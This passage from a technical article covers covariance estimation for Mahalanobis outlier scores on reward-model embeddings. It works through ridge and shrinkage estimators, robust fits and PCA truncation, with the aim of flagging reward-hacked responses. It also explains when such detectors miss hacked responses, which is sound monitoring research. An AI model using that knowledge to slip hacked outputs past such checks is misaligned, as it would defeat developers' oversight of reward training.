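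f(x) = √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πγx), where a = (1 − √γ)² and b = (1 + √γ)².

Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, with two responses per dimension (γ = 0.5), the sample eigenvalues range from about 0.09 to about 2.9 even when every true eigenvalue is 1. Some directions therefore appear to have about 34 times as much variance as others. Analysts often plot the sample eigenvalues in descending order to decide how many directions matter. Here the plot would decline smoothly and suggest structure that does not exist.

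The sample eigenvalues still average 1 because the overestimates and underestimates cancel. The Mahalanobis score weights each direction by the inverse of its eigenvalue, and the errors in these weights don't cancel. A weight that should be 1 falls to 0.34 at the largest eigenvalue but rises to 11.7 at the smallest. The average weight is 1/(1 − γ) = 2, which accounts for the doubling in the table above.

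Inversion magnifies errors in small eigenvalues because a small error e in an eigenvalue λ changes its weight, 1/λ, by about e/λ². Underestimating an eigenvalue by 0.05 raises its weight from 1 to about 1.05 if the true eigenvalue is 1, but from 10 to 20 if it is 0.1. When all the true variances are equal, the directions that get inflated weights depend only on chance. Another reference set of the same size would inflate different directions and flag different responses.

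True eigenvalues are rarely equal in practice. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) describes the variance in language models' hidden states as uneven and tending towards low rank. When n > p, the law still applies after each principal direction is rescaled by its true standard deviation. This rescaling makes all the true variances equal and leaves every Mahalanobis score unchanged. At γ = 0.5, the ratio of estimated to true variance still ranges from about 0.09 to 2.9 across directions.

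Here is what the law gives for the reward models in the earlier table, if all their responses were independent:

| Responses per dimension | Lowest ratio of estimated to true variance | Highest ratio | Average fresh score divided by p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (legal model, 2,244 pairs) | 0.002 | 3.8 | 11 |
| 7.8 (reward head from *OR Else*) | 0.41 | 1.84 | 1.15 |
| 19 (legal model, about 39,000 pairs) | 0.59 | 1.51 | 1.06 |
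| 39 (Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1) | 0.71 | 1.35 | 1.03 |

Even with 39 responses per dimension, the variance estimate is off by about 30% in the worst directions. Errors of that size probably do little harm to the overall score because they largely average out over 4,096 directions.

The low-variance directions may also not deserve so much weight. *ReMaD* (2026), a paper on outlier detection with pretrained models, points out that a training set may occupy only a small part of a model's embedding space. Dividing by the near-zero eigenvalues outside that part then magnifies noise. More data would make those eigenvalues more accurate, but they would remain small.

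### What the formulas assume

The equal scores, the zero for unseen directions and the average reference score require no particular distribution. The formula for fresh responses requires independent Gaussian embeddings. The Marchenko–Pastur law has the weaker requirement that the data be a linear mixture of independent, identically distributed variables with a finite fourth moment. The law describes a limit, but El Karoui got reasonable to good results from a method built on it once p exceeded about 30.

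The weaker requirement still restricts the geometry of the data. In high dimensions with roughly equal variances, vectors that meet it all have nearly the same length and are nearly at right angles to one another. El Karoui and Kösters (2018), in *Geometric sensitivity of random matrix results*, therefore study a wider model, in which each deviation from the mean is such a vector multiplied by a random factor Rᵢ, so some responses lie farther out than others. If Rᵢ² averages 1, the true covariance is unchanged, but the inverse of the fitted covariance behaves differently.

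Their theorems cover a sample covariance with a positive matrix added to it, as in a ridge term. Letting that addition shrink to zero for n > p, a step that the theorems do not cover, gives an equation for the factor k by which the average fresh score exceeds p:

average over the reference set of kR² / (1 + k(p/n)R²) = 1.

When every R equals 1, this gives k = 1/(1 − p/n), as before. If instead half the responses have R² = 0.2 and the other half have R² = 1.8, the outer half lie three times as far from the mean as the inner half. At p/n = 0.5, k is then 3.3 instead of 2. For p = 128 and n = 256, the average score of ordinary fresh responses would be about 427 instead of 260, even though the true covariance and the amount of data are the same.

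Preference pairs produce this pattern. If the two responses in a Gaussian pair correlate at ρ in every direction, their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are independent, with covariances (1 + ρ)Σ and (1 − ρ)Σ. Replacing the responses with these two vectors leaves the sample covariance essentially unchanged. At ρ = 0.8 the vectors correspond to R² = 1.8 and 0.2, so 128 pairs give the factor of 3.3. Putting the effective sample size of 156 into the Gaussian formula would suggest an average score of about 770, which is much too high, because that size is right for estimating a variance but not for estimating the inverse covariance.

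For the legal model with 2,244 pairs, the equation gives a factor of about 30 at ρ = 0.8, compared with 11 for independent responses. An ordinary new response would then score around 120,000, instead of 4,096 under the true covariance. The fitted covariance can be inverted, but the inverse is hardly usable without a ridge term or other shrinkage.

Embeddings can also vary in length for reasons unrelated to pairing. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared the feature lengths of image classifiers with those of simulated Gaussian data. Lengths in SwinV2-B, which has 1,024 features, varied far more than in the simulated data, both within and between classes. Images with long feature vectors got high outlier scores whether or not they were outliers, and the detector missed many outliers with short vectors. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, it also accepted 58.2% of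 the outliers, compared with 31.3% for another classifier whose lengths looked roughly Gaussian. The covariance was estimated from more than a million images, so a shortage of data cannot explain the difference.

Reward models may be less affected by this because many language models rescale the final hidden vector to a standard length, then multiply each feature by a fixed weight, before passing it to the reward head. Distances from the mean can still vary, particularly if the prompts fall into a few distinct topics.

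A developer can check this by plotting histograms of the vectors' lengths and of the scalar products between them, as El Karoui and Kösters suggest. The right comparison is simulated Gaussian data with a similar covariance, because lengths vary even in Gaussian data when a few directions dominate. If the eigenvalues fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on up to p = 4,096, the standard deviation of the squared length is about 20% of its mean, compared with 2% if the eigenvalues are equal.

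The formulas apply to an embedding fixed before the reference set is drawn, but a reward model has usually been trained on those same responses. If training makes their embeddings cluster more tightly than those of new responses, the gap between reference scores and new scores will be wider than the formulas predict, even when n is many times p. Scoring held-out responses to new prompts would reveal this wider gap.

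## Ridge terms and shrinkage estimators

A ridge term is a constant λ that a developer adds to every eigenvalue of the sample covariance before inverting it. The inverse then exists for any number of responses, and no direction gets a weight above 1/λ. The most common shrinkage estimator ranks responses exactly as a ridge term of some size does, so the practical question for both is how large λ should be. The best λ depends on where the outliers lie, but the standard formulas for choosing it do not include this.

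### The ridge score

Let ℓ₁, …, ℓ_p be the eigenvalues of the sample covariance S, and v₁, …, v_p its eigenvectors. (From here on, λ without an index is the ridge term, not the weight of a reward penalty.) Replacing S⁻¹ with (S + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, gives the ridge score

d²_λ = ∑ⱼ (vⱼᵀ(z − μ))² / (ℓⱼ + λ).

In an unseen direction, ℓⱼ is zero, so the weight is 1/λ. Together, the unseen directions contribute ‖r‖²/λ, where r is the part of the deviation z − μ that lies in them.

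When λ is tiny, the contribution from r, the deviation in unseen directions, dominates the score, and new responses are ranked by ‖r‖² alone. The pseudo-inverse instead leaves r out of the score. Suppose p = 4,096, n = 2,000 and every true variance is 1. With λ = 0.001, the unseen directions add about 2.1 million to the score of an ordinary new response, while all the other directions together add about 1,900. The reference responses have no deviation in unseen directions, so none of them can score above 1,998. A threshold taken from their scores would flag every new response.

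Some software gets close to this limit by accident when it adds *jitter*, a small constant, to the diagonal until a matrix factorisation succeeds. Jitter is a ridge term whose size depends on rounding error, not on the variance of the embeddings. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), a paper on finding defects in photographs of industrial products, lists jitter without shrinkage as an option, though its own baselines use a fixed amount of shrinkage. It also mentions an eigenvalue floor, which raises small eigenvalues to a minimum and leaves the large ones alone.

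When λ is much larger than every eigenvalue, all the weights are close to 1/λ, and the score ranks responses by ordinary Euclidean distance. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the variances were 9 and 1, and A scored 18/9 while B scored 12.5/1. With a ridge, they score 18/(9 + λ) and 12.5/(1 + λ). At λ = 3, B scores 3.1, but the threshold that flags 1% of ordinary responses is now about 5.3, so B is not flagged. Once λ exceeds 17.2, A ranks above B.

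A developer with few responses can compute the ridge score without forming a p × p matrix. Let X be the n × p matrix of reference deviations, as before, and let δ = z − μ. The n × n matrix K = XXᵀ holds the scalar products between reference deviations, and the list k = Xδ holds their scalar products with the new one. The Sherman–Morrison–Woodbury identity, a standard formula for inverses, then gives

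d²_λ = (1/λ) [‖δ‖² − kᵀ(K + (n − 1)λI)⁻¹k].

The bracket is the squared deviation minus the part that the reference responses account for. With n = 1,000 and p = 4,096, K has one million entries, compared with 16.8 million for S, and scoring a response takes about 5 million multiplications instead of 17 million. For small λ, the two terms in the bracket are nearly equal, so the subtraction needs double precision.

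A similar matrix sets the width of confidence bounds for linear rewards, for example in *UniScale* (2026), a method for routing prompts between models.

### Linear shrinkage is a ridge on another scale

Linear shrinkage replaces the sample covariance with a weighted average,

Σ_α = (1 − α)S + αmI, where m = tr(S)/p.

Here m is the mean eigenvalue, and α, between 0 and 1, is the shrinkage intensity. The eigenvectors stay the same, and each eigenvalue moves a fraction α of the way towards m. *Large-dimensional behavior of regularized Maronna's M-estimators of covariance matrices* (Auguin, Morales-Jimenez and colleagues, 2018) also calls this kind of estimate "diagonal loading" or "ridge regression".

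For α below 1, the equivalence takes one line. The new eigenvalues are

(1 − α)ℓⱼ + αm = (1 − α)(ℓⱼ + λ), with λ = αm/(1 − α).

The shrinkage score is therefore 1/(1 − α) times the ridge score. Multiplying all scores by one positive number doesn't change their order, so the two methods have the same AUROC and flag the same responses whenever the threshold is a percentile of the scores. A ridge term λ corresponds to shrinkage with α = λ/(λ + m).

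The factor does matter when a developer subtracts the score from the reward, optimising r(x, y) − w·d² with a fixed weight w. Replacing a ridge of λ = m with the equivalent shrinkage, α = 0.5, doubles every penalty. At α = 0.9, the penalty is ten times that of the equivalent ridge. If the penalty uses the distance instead of its square, the factors are √2 and √10.

As regularisation increases, the ridge score and its penalty fall towards zero, while the shrinkage score tends to ‖z − μ‖²/m, which averages about p for ordinary responses. Comparing several values of λ at a fixed w therefore partly means comparing weak penalties with strong ones. Dividing the scores by their average on held-out ordinary responses removes this effect.

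### The Ledoit–Wolf and OAS formulas

The most widely used rule for α comes from Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*. Write xᵢ for the deviation of reference response i from the mean, let S = (1/n) ∑ᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, and let ‖A‖² be the sum of the squared entries of a matrix A, divided by p. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the mean eigenvalue, m = tr(S)/p.
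2. Compute the spread of the sample eigenvalues, V = ‖S − mI‖², which is the average of (ℓⱼ − m)².
3. Estimate the error of S from how much the single responses disagree with it, E = (1/n²) ∑ᵢ ‖xᵢxᵢᵀ − S‖².
4. Set α = min(E, V)/V.

The sample eigenvalues are more spread out than the true ones, and Ledoit and Wolf prove that the expected excess equals the expected error of S. The ratio E/V therefore estimates the fraction of the observed spread that is noise. If all of the spread is noise, α is 1 and the estimate is a multiple of the identity. Step 3 doesn't require forming n separate matrices, because the sum equals (∑ᵢ‖xᵢ‖⁴ − n tr(S²))/p.

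Suppose four reference responses have deviations (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) along two perpendicular directions. S then has eigenvalues 9 and 1, as in the earlier example, so m = 5 and V = 16. Each xᵢxᵢᵀ differs from S only in its two off-diagonal entries, by 3 or −3, so E = 4 · 9/16 = 2.25. This gives α = 2.25/16 ≈ 0.14, and the shrunken eigenvalues are 8.44 and 1.56.

Chen, Wiesel and colleagues (2009), in *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation*, proposed a different rule for small samples. For Gaussian data they derive the α with the lowest expected squared error, which depends on the unknown true covariance. They insert an estimate of that covariance, compute α, use it to update the estimate, and repeat. The repetition converges to a closed formula, the oracle approximating shrinkage estimator, or OAS:

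α = min( [(1 − 2/p) tr(S²) + tr(S)²] / [(n + 1 − 2/p)(tr(S²) − tr(S)²/p)], 1 ).

In the example this is 100/128, or 0.78. The effect on the two responses is large:

| Estimate | α | Equivalent ridge λ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample covariance | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12.5 |
| Ledoit–Wolf | 0.14 | 0.82 | 2.13 | 8.0 |
| OAS | 0.78 | 17.9 | 3.06 | 3.03 |

At the old threshold of 9.21, only the plain score flags B. With OAS, A even ranks slightly above it.

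The formulas give such different results here because the four deviations have equal length. The Ledoit–Wolf formula uses the lengths of the individual responses, through ‖xᵢ‖⁴, which gives a low measure of disagreement. OAS uses only S and assumes the lengths that Gaussian data would have. When the lengths of embeddings vary more than those of Gaussian data, Ledoit–Wolf shrinks more instead, as it should. With very few responses, OAS is safer. Chen and colleagues point out that the Ledoit–Wolf formula doesn't shrink at all when given a single response. In their simulations OAS had the lower error, especially when n was much smaller than p.

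The scikit-learn library leaves out the 2/p terms because they hardly matter for large p, according to a comment in Debian's *_shrunk_covariance.py*. They matter when p = 2, and that version would return α = 1 here. *Shrinkage MMSE estimators of covariances beyond the zero-mean and stationary variance assumptions* (2024) extends OAS to data with an unknown mean and non-constant variance.

Step 3 assumes independent responses, but the two responses in a preference pair are correlated. For Gaussian pairs with the same correlation ρ in every direction, the true error of S is 1 + ρ² times the formula's estimate. At ρ = 0.8, α should be about 1.6 times as large, unless it is already near 1. A developer can correct for this by averaging xᵢxᵢᵀ over the two responses in each pair, comparing each average with S, and using the number of pairs in place of n.

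### Small error in the covariance, large error in the score

Ledoit–Wolf and OAS are both designed to minimize the squared error in the covariance matrix. An error of 0.1 adds the same amount to that squared error whether it is in a large eigenvalue or a small one, but it distorts the Mahalanobis score far more when it is in a small one.

An uneven spectrum can make the resulting ridge much too small. With p = 4,096, n = 2,000 and true eigenvalues of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, Chen and colleagues' formula for the best α under squared error gives 0.024. The mean eigenvalue is 0.0022, so λ is about 0.00005, less than a quarter of the smallest true eigenvalue. Each unseen direction then gets more than four times the largest weight the true covariance would give any direction.

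A standard approximation from random matrix theory gives an average true variance of about 0.0006 in the unseen directions, eleven times λ. Those directions alone would add about 24,000 to an ordinary response's score, which should average 4,096 in total. The estimate still has the lowest expected squared error of any linear shrinkage estimate. Ledoit and Wolf show that the best linear shrinkage reduces this error by exactly the fraction α, which here is 2.4%.

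The ridge can also be much too large, because λ is proportional to the mean eigenvalue m, which a few large eigenvalues can raise. Suppose that of 4,096 directions, one has a variance of 40,960, one has a variance of 0.01 and the rest have a variance of 1. The mean eigenvalue is then 11, and a fixed α of 0.1 gives λ = 1.2. A deviation of 1 in the direction with variance 0.01 would add 100 to the true score. With the ridge it adds only 0.8, about what a deviation of 0.1 should add. If hacked responses differ from ordinary ones mainly in that direction, the score will miss them.

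### Diagonal targets

Shrinking towards the diagonal of S avoids part of this problem. The estimate (1 − α)S + α diag(S) keeps each feature's variance and reduces only the covariances between features, so a feature with a huge variance no longer raises the variance of the others.

This is the same as dividing each feature by its standard deviation, then shrinking the resulting correlation matrix towards the identity. The proof above therefore applies to the rescaled features, on which the estimate ranks responses in the same order as a ridge of α/(1 − α). *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a study of outlier detection in documents, text and images, also standardises the features before applying Ledoit–Wolf.

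The diagonal target depends on the coordinates. If the variance is concentrated in a direction that mixes thousands of features, each feature carries only a small share of it, so rescaling changes little. With α = 1, the estimate ignores all correlations. In the example of A and B, both features have variance 5, so the diagonal alone gives A a score of 3.6 and B a score of 2.5, and B's score no longer reflects its departure from the usual correlation.

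JuliaHub's *Linear shrinkage estimators* lists six shrinkage targets, including one with a common correlation between all features. The closed formulas do not cover every target, though OAS has been extended to the diagonal one. *Linear Shrinkage Estimation of Covariance Matrices Using Low-Complexity Cross-Validation* (2018) offers a leave-one-out method that works for general targets and takes little compute.

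### Nonlinear shrinkage

Linear shrinkage moves every eigenvalue by the same fraction. Nonlinear shrinkage keeps the sample eigenvectors but corrects each eigenvalue separately. Ledoit and Wolf (2012) developed a practical version in *Nonlinear Shrinkage Estimation of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices* because linear shrinkage hardly improves on S when the true eigenvalues are widely dispersed, as they usually are for embeddings.

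Under squared error, the best eigenvalue to pair with the sample eigenvector vⱼ is vⱼᵀΣvⱼ, the true variance along that vector. It generally differs from every true eigenvalue because vⱼ differs from the true eigenvectors. Computing it exactly requires Σ, but for large n and p it depends on the distribution of the sample eigenvalues in a known way, so the data are enough to estimate it.

Minimising the error in the inverse instead gives a best weight of vⱼᵀΣ⁻¹vⱼ, which isn't the reciprocal of the best variance. Suppose a sample eigenvector lies halfway between two true directions with variances 9 and 1. The variance along it is 5, so taking the reciprocal of the variance gives a weight of 0.2. Minimising the error in the inverse gives the average of 1/9 and 1, or 0.56. Ledoit and Wolf report "markedly better results" from estimating the inverse directly, by which they mean a more accurate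 inverse matrix. The choice is less clear for an outlier score, because an ordinary response should contribute 1 on average along this eigenvector. It does so with a weight of 0.2, but contributes 2.8 with a weight of 0.56. *Eigenvector overlaps in large sample covariance matrices and nonlinear shrinkage estimators* (Lin and Pan, 2024) describes how the choice of error measure determines the correction in general.

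The 2012 method requires more responses than dimensions and a slow numerical search. *Analytical Nonlinear Shrinkage of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2020) replaced the search with a formula. *Quadratic shrinkage for large covariance matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2022) gave another formula, which pulls the inverse eigenvalues towards two targets instead of one.

An estimator that has no preferred coordinates must give the same weight to every direction in which the sample has no variance, because rotating those directions among themselves leaves S unchanged. With 2,000 responses and p = 4,096, a single number sets the weight of 2,097 directions, as it does with a ridge. The estimator's flexibility helps only in the other 1,999. According to *Spectrum Estimation* (2014), an estimator that keeps the sample eigenvectors cannot converge to the true covariance when p grows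 along with n, though it can still be useful.

### Reference sets that contain outliers

So far every reference response has counted equally, so if some of them are outliers, they inflate the variance in the directions where a new outlier should stand out. Suppose ordinary responses have mean 0 and variance 1 in some direction, and 5% of the reference set consists of hacked responses at 10. The fitted mean is then 0.5 and the fitted variance 5.7, so a new hacked response at 10 adds 16 to the score instead of 100. A ridge doesn't help, since it only adds to the variance.

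Robust estimators give distant reference responses less weight. The regularised version that Auguin and colleagues analyse solves

Z = (1 − α)(1/n) ∑ᵢ u(xᵢᵀZ⁻¹xᵢ/p) xᵢxᵢᵀ + αI,

where Z is the estimated covariance and u is a weight that never rises as the response's score rises. In one common choice, u stays constant until the score reaches p and then declines. Since Z appears on both sides, the calculation alternates between scoring the responses and refitting the covariance.

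When n is smaller than p, the ridge term αI makes it possible to use scores to distinguish good reference responses from bad. Under the pseudo-inverse, all reference responses have the same score, and with a tiny ridge the scores are still almost equal. A developer who wants protection against contamination therefore needs enough regularisation to separate the reference scores.

Auguin and colleagues prove that, on clean data with large n and p and the best α for each, these robust estimators reach the same squared error as linear shrinkage. In a preference dataset, though, a distant response may be about a rare topic rather than hacked. Down-weighting it would make ordinary responses on that topic look more suspicious.

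Another method, from *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), adjusts the covariance for each new input, but only in directions outside the main variation of the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a score computed by reducing the number of dimensions and then fitting a robust covariance.

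### Choosing λ on held-out responses

Instead of using a formula, a developer can fit the covariance for several values of α and see which best predicts responses that played no part in the fit. For a Gaussian model, the loss on a held-out response z is, apart from a constant,

½ [log det Σ_α + (z − μ)ᵀ Σ_α⁻¹ (z − μ)].

The first term grows when the variances are too large, because the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. The second term is the response's score, which grows when the variances are too small. In the unseen directions alone, the loss is lowest when their common variance equals the average squared deviation of held-out responses per direction. That average is easy to compute and makes a good starting value for λ. In the example with eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, it would be about 0.0006, compared with 0.00005 under squared error.

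Setting aside a separate held-out set is expensive when data are few. Leave-one-out validation holds out each response in turn, and Theiler, in *The incredible shrinking covariance estimator* (2012), explains a shortcut that needs only one matrix inverse for each α. Let β = (1 − α)/(n − 1) and G = nβS + αT, where T is the target, and let rᵢ = xᵢᵀG⁻¹xᵢ. The score that response i would have received if it had been left out is then

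rᵢ / (1 − βrᵢ),

and the determinant has an equally short correction. The formula treats the mean and the target as fixed. For preference data, the developer should leave out all the responses to a prompt together. Otherwise the other response in the pair remains in the fit, and λ comes out too small.

Theiler tested the method on Gaussian samples with the covariance of a hyperspectral image, which records 224 colour channels. The estimates of the best α over 20 draws fell roughly in these ranges:

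| Samples n | Identity target | Diagonal target |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.0001–0.0005 | 0.004–0.008 |
| 224 | 0.00004–0.00006 | 0.00014–0.00022 |
| 1,120 | 0.000008–0.000014 | 0.000015–0.00003 |
| 5,600 | 0.0000015–0.0000035 | 0.000002–0.000008 |

These values are tiny even with about five times as many channels as samples. Chen and colleagues' formula for Gaussian data implies that, with 45 samples and 224 channels, the α that minimises squared error in the covariance is at least 0.043 whatever the eigenvalues are, which is at least 85 times the value that maximises held-out likelihood for the identity target. So minimising squared error would have given far too large a ridge on this image, although it gave one far too small in the example with slowly falling eigenvalues. We can't tell directly from either result how many outliers a score would catch, because Theiler measured likelihood.

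Choosing a tuning criterion that matches the estimator's purpose seems to help. Husmann, Shivarova and Steinert (2019), in *Cross-validated covariance estimators for high-dimensional minimum-variance portfolios*, tuned several estimators on four sets of US share returns. In most cases, the portfolios had the lowest risk when the tuning criterion was portfolio risk. Nonlinear shrinkage was the exception and gained little from tuning. For a reward model, the equivalent would be to choose λ by the AUROC on known hacked responses. The danger is that the outlier score would then detect those hacks but miss new ones.

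### Where the outliers lie

To see how much this can matter, take 128 directions, half with variance 9 and half with variance 1, and suppose the covariance is known exactly. A hacked response deviates along a single direction by enough to add 100 to the true score. A ridge reduces that contribution by the factor v/(v + λ), where v is the variance of the direction, but it also reduces the ordinary variation in the scores. The useful comparison is the increase divided by the standard deviation of ordinary scores:

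| Ridge λ | Deviation along variance 9 | Deviation along variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 2.8 |

The same ridge term makes one kind of hack easier to detect and the other much harder. Developers cannot calculate from ordinary responses which kind to expect.

Wang and Jiang (2018), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, found a similar dependence in classification. They simulated two groups in 100 dimensions, with 100 samples each, and separated the group means along the first, the fiftieth or the last eigenvector. The best possible error rate was 10% in all three cases, but λ affected the actual error rate differently in each. They also give a direct estimate of the best λ, which assumes that the standardised difference between the group means is spread evenly over all the eigenvectors.

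Researchers disagree about where real outliers lie. Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2021), in *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that the directions with little variation matter most, and that features that vary in the training data carry little information about what is unusual. If every training image shows a pentagon, the number of sides is an invariant, and an image that breaks it is an outlier. On this view, the Mahalanobis score works because it gives large weights to near-constant directions, and a large ridge would discard the signal. With fewer responses than dimensions, however, every unseen direction looks like a perfect invariant, and most of these apparent invariants are accidents of the sample.

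Balachandran describes the opposite case, in which the signal lies in high-variance directions and dividing by the variance suppresses it. A linear classifier trained on labelled outliers separated them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only to ordinary data matched it. The difference was sometimes small. On a document benchmark with memos as the outliers, a Mahalanobis score reached 0.937 and the classifier 0.985. Balachandran also cites work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which moving the covariance towards the identity, as a larger ridge does, improved detection.

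### What shrinkage gained in experiments

Talur and colleagues provide the most direct test with scarce data. Besides fitting the covariance to 30,000 requests instead of 60, which raised the AUROC from 85.0% to 98.9% at p = 768, they kept the small samples and changed only the estimator. The plain score uses the pseudo-inverse, "shrinkage" has a fixed α of 0.1, and "diagonal" ignores all correlations. ROSTD and SNIPS are further datasets of requests to voice assistants, and the coarse version of ROSTD has only three kinds of request. The table gives average AUROCs over 20 runs:

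| Dataset | Requests in the covariance | Plain | Shrinkage | Ledoit–Wolf | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, coarse | 15 | 71.4% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.5% |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.1% | 94.4% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| CLINC150 | 1,500 | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.0% | 95.7% |

With 60 requests, shrinkage closed about two thirds of the gap to the covariance estimated from 30,000. At the threshold that caught 95% of the unknown requests on ROSTD, the plain score wrongly flagged 36% of the known ones, and the shrinkage score 19%. With 1,500 requests on CLINC150, about two per dimension, both scores wrongly flagged about 18%.

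On the smallest sets, the diagonal estimate did nearly as well as shrinkage although it contains no correlations, so most of the gain there probably came from giving the unseen directions some weight. The exact α also mattered little, since results with the fixed value and the Ledoit–Wolf value differed by at most 0.1 points. Results on the smallest sets varied by several points between runs, so the small differences between the three corrected estimates mean little.

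Doorenbos and colleagues saw much less benefit. They applied Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage in a Mahalanobis detector tested in 73 image experiments and reported that it had "limited impact" on overall performance, but they gave no figures for the comparison. Their detector adds up distances from several layers of an image network. Many of their training sets contain thousands of images, so a shortage of data probably affected only some of the experiments.

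The two findings are compatible if shrinkage helps mainly when n is well below p, as the table suggests. A reward model with 1,000 preference pairs and 4,096 dimensions has about half a response per dimension. That is more than SNIPS or ROSTD, which have less than a tenth of a request per dimension, and less than CLINC150 with 750 requests, which has about one. The gains on these datasets ranged from half a point to more than twenty. But Talur and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier to separate known kinds of request, and a reward model has no such classes, so their results are weak evidence of how many hacked responses a ridge would help to catch.

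## Projecting onto principal components

A ridge keeps all p directions and limits the weight of the worst ones. Principal component analysis, or PCA, instead drops most directions and computes the score in the few that remain, where even a small reference set has many responses per direction. The score can then miss outliers that differ from ordinary responses mainly in the dropped directions, and published experiments give conflicting results on how common such outliers are.

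### Scoring inside the top k directions

To fit the score, subtract the reference mean from every embedding and find the k eigenvectors of the sample covariance with the largest eigenvalues. These are the top principal components. A new deviation δ = z − μ then gets a score from its coordinates along them and from nothing else:

d²ₖ = ∑ (vⱼᵀδ)² / ℓⱼ, summed over j = 1, …, k.

Projecting onto the top k principal components gives every other direction a weight of zero. The pseudo-inverse is the special case in which k is as large as the data allow, which is why it gives all reference responses the same score when n is below p. With a smaller k, the reference scores vary and average k(n − 1)/n. With 2,000 responses and k = 100, there are 20 responses per direction, and scoring a response takes about 410,000 multiplications instead of 17 million.

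In the running example, with variance 9 along (1, 1) and variance 1 along (1, −1), setting k = 1 keeps only the (1, 1) direction. Response A still scores 2. Response B, which had a full score of 12.5 and was flagged as an outlier, now scores 0 because its whole deviation lies in the dropped direction.

*Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) points out that the full Mahalanobis distance rises most steeply outside the leading principal components. Keeping only those components therefore necessarily removes the directions in which the full score is most sensitive.

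Researchers have used such scores on neural networks. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) computes a Mahalanobis score in a 16-dimensional subspace for each class of image, so that even a class with few images has a usable covariance. The scores for language-model activations in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) include a variant that uses only the top principal components.

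### Adding the residual

The part of the deviation outside the span is the residual, and its squared length is easy to get without computing any more eigenvectors:

‖r‖² = ‖δ‖² − ∑ (vⱼᵀδ)², again over the top k.

A developer can add ‖r‖²/s² to the score, where s² is the average squared residual per dropped direction. This weights every dropped direction by 1/s² instead of zero. In the example, s² is 1 and B scores 12.5 again.

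When the projection drops more than one direction, equal weights restore only part of the sensitivity. If two dropped directions have variances 1.9 and 0.1, their mean s² is 1, so a deviation of 1 along the second direction adds 1 to the score. With the correct weight, it would add 10.

Estimating s² from held-out responses is important because PCA picks the directions that leave the smallest residuals in the reference set. The reference residuals are therefore too short, and at k = n − 1 they are all zero. At p = 4,096 and k = 100, the kept directions contribute about 100 to an ordinary response's score and the residual contributes about 3,996, so a separate threshold for each part often makes more sense than one for the sum.

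Could each residual direction have its own weight? For PCA this leads back to the start, since the score in the top k directions plus a variance-weighted residual is exactly the full Mahalanobis score. For a nonlinear projection it is a different method, which Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, tested on medical images. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an embedding and then reconstructs it, and scored the reconstruction error. The table gives the AUROC averaged over five tests, and for the one with the least data, 1,535 pictures of skin lesions:

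| Score | All tests | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| PCA residual, equal weights | 85.0% | 57.3% |
| Autoencoder residual, equal weights | 81.6% | 50.9% |
| Autoencoder residual, weighted by variance | 86.0% | 59.2% |
| Mahalanobis score with class means | 85.3% | 57.2% |

Weighting raised the autoencoder's average by 4.5 points, but the plain PCA residual came within a point of the best score. The embeddings had 384 dimensions, so even the skin-lesion set had four images per dimension. With only half a response per dimension, the residual covariance would be singular and would need its own ridge.

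Giving the residual some weight probably matters when data are scarce, as weighting the unseen directions did in Talur and colleagues' smallest chatbot datasets. But they did not test a smaller k with a residual.

### Share of variance, and the ReMaD rule

The usual way to choose k is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the total variance. Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, kept 99.5% of the variance for image classifiers, which removed up to 90% of the dimensions.

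If k is chosen to retain a fixed share of the variance, it depends heavily on how fast the eigenvalues fall. If the p = 4,096 eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a 95% share takes about 2,630 components and a 99.5% share about 3,920. With 2,000 responses, the sample covariance has only 1,999 nonzero eigenvalues, so this rule must give a smaller k, but only because there are too few responses. The rule also can't distinguish structure from noise, and would keep most of those 1,999 directions even if all true variances were equal.

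*ReMaD* adjusts the share of variance it keeps to the shape of the spectrum. It keeps components until the running total reaches 95%, and stops there if the last component's eigenvalue is more than 1% of the largest one, which it treats as a sign of a thick tail. Otherwise it continues to 99%. It then scores inside the span of the kept components and ignores the residual. In the example with slowly falling eigenvalues, the eigenvalue at the 95% point is about 0.04% of the largest, so the rule continues to 99% and keeps about 3,750 of the 4,096 directions.

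The paper tested this on embeddings from three pretrained image models. It used four datasets of ordinary images, each with two groups of outliers, one similar to the ordinary images and one less similar. The truncated score beat both the full Mahalanobis score and the Euclidean distance in 22 of the 24 averages. The gains were largest on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, where the AUROC for the less similar outliers rose from 77.4% to 82.5%, from 85.6% to 90.5% and from 82.8% to 90.6% for the three models. On the other three datasets, no gain was much above one point.

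These embeddings had 512 to 768 dimensions, and the paper leaves settings with few examples to future work. ImageNet has more than a million training images, so the improvement there can't come from repairing a badly estimated covariance. The improvement suggests that the last few per cent of the variance carried little information about those outliers. It is untested whether the rule also picks a good k when n is below p.

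### The edge of the noise

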